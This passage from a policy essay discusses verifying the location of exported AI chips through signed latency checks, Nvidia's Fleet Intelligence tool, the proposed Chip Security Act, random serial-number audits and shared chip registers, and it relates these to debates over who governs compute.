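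A slow reply is harder to interpret because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the signal may have taken an indirect route. The check is good at confirming that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is somewhere else.

With several servers, the method can also estimate a position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes drawing a circle around each server, with the estimated distance as its radius, and finding where the circles overlap. The result is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Johor from Singapore.

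The method would be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the software at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server range is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a lower figure, under $1 million over several years, but for only several dozen servers. Even the highest estimate is less than the price of 40 smuggled B300 chips in October 2026.

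There is less agreement on how long it would take. One estimate in Transformer is six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. Researchers have already made a basic version work on H100s. The longer estimate may be more realistic for a version that can resist a government or a rich company, since Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined owner could interfere with the timing or the servers.

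### What a location check would have caught

Signed replies would have helped most against the dummy servers in the Supermicro case. The dummies allegedly carried copied labels and serial numbers, but a dummy has no working chip, so it cannot sign a reply.

Megaspeed is a harder test for location checks. If the checks had placed the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's inventory in Malaysia, the main question about the company would be settled. If the chips had not responded, investigators would have known sooner that something was wrong, but not what, because a chip stored in a warehouse doesn't respond either. The method can't locate a chip until somebody installs it and connects it to a network, and much smuggling happens before that, while the chips are in transit.

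Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs no network. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or similar office. A small sample can catch a large diversion:

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

where n is the number of chips requested. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, a request for ten would include at least one of them 99% of the time. An owner who had diverted only 1% would be much safer, since BIS would need to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of catching it. Data centres swap out faulty chips anyway, so the burden on honest owners should be small. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

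None of these checks identifies who is using the chips. If a Beijing developer rents chips in Johor to train its next model, the chips stay where they are supposed to be, and their responses to location checks will be prompt and correctly signed. Location checks therefore have to work alongside the November rule's know-your-customer duties, and they don't make those duties easier.

### From voluntary tool to legal duty

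Nvidia has built much of what a location check needs. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers to monitor their chips. The program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but only the two newest can sign their reports, so an H100 cannot prove its identity this way.

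At first the program was voluntary. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that by early November 2026 cloud companies in South-East Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at some foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, for use in BIS audits (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia gave no start date and no penalty for refusing.

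The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. If it covered exactly 100,000 and all were B200s, they would supply about 250,000 H100-equivalents, just over 1% of the roughly 20 million worldwide. The new requirement should raise that share. Its success will depend on whether Nvidia is willing to stop selling to a good customer that refuses to comply.

The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would require such checks on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

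The bill may be weaker than its supporters hope, because it does not require signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that companies could also comply through site inspections or sworn statements. A sworn statement would not have stopped a group willing to build dummy servers. The bill also would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

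The main American semiconductor industry association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March as untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do what it requires. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's own tool makes it hard to argue that the bill is unworkable, at least for the newest chips.

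The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that the features required for location checks could create new weaknesses in the systems that depend on the chips. A check that times a signed message from the chip doesn't need access to the customer's data or a way to shut the chip down, so it could add little risk if the software is simple. Foreign buyers may not believe that, and China's authorities have already questioned Nvidia over the security of its chips.

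Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to run an advanced chip. Each chip would have to confirm its licence before connecting. This would give the US government an off switch, which the Chip Security Act does not include, and would give foreign customers a much stronger reason to object.

### Who gets to govern compute?

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through chips, but that approach helps only governments that have some control over the chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips good enough for training the "Compute North" and those with older chips, better suited to running finished models, the "Compute South". Most of the world is "Compute Desert", with no public cloud hardware for AI. In their 2023 count, only 15 places outside the United States and China offered even the A100, a chip from 2020. Eleven of the 15 were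 later in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, so the rule would have helped to preserve the existing distribution of compute.

In 2023 the count included one AI-capable site in Malaysia, with chips from 2017. Three years later, the state of Johor alone has some of the largest clusters outside the United States and China. But hosting them has given Malaysia less control than the argument about territory might suggest, and for now the United States has more power over them because it controls the supply of chips. Malaysia can inspect the buildings or cut the power, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether the next shipment of chips arrives and whether a Chinese tenant may stay.

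Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI Regulation*, are more concerned with whether governments will want to use such power. Governments compete for AI companies, and companies play them off against each other. If every country writes its own rules, companies can look for the most lenient ones, but they also face the cost of complying with many different regimes. Groups of like-minded countries could reduce both problems by agreeing on common rules, though Lancieri and colleagues expect national interests to get in the way.

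The Diffusion Rule fits their account well. Washington tried to create a club by decree and choose its members, and both industry and the excluded countries pushed back. The laws in California, New York and Brussels fit it less well. Companies have lobbied against these laws but cannot escape them by moving chips, which removes the simplest kind of arbitrage. Sastry and colleagues' argument is strongest for activity that can be detected only through chips, such as an undeclared training run by a developer that doesn't sell or publish anything.

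Some newer proposals would make location less important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses giving each AI chip a tamper-resistant processor that could enforce rules directly. If that worked, a government would hardly need to know where the chip was. No chip on the market is secure enough for this yet, and whoever held the keys to these processors would have enormous power over everyone else's data centres.

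### A shared register

Other proposals start with a list of chips and their owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the countries that produce advanced chips, supported by an audited register and location checks. Members could sell ordinary chips to each other. They could sell countries outside the agreement chips with limited networking, which are harder to combine into a training cluster. Unlike under the Diffusion Rule, members would choose to join.

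An agreement among producers would provide a record of every chip made, but tracking resales would require help from the countries where the chips end up. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central register, but they doubt that every foreign government would supply the re-export records it needs. Host countries have some reason to cooperate, because they may otherwise lose access to chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the two governments agreed, comparing those disclosures with the monthly reports that BIS now gets from suppliers would be a modest start on a shared register.

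Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared, and it missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. A chip register would also miss any hardware that nobody had entered in it. But inspectors could register advanced chips at the factory, before they reached an owner who might hide them, because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such chips in 2023.
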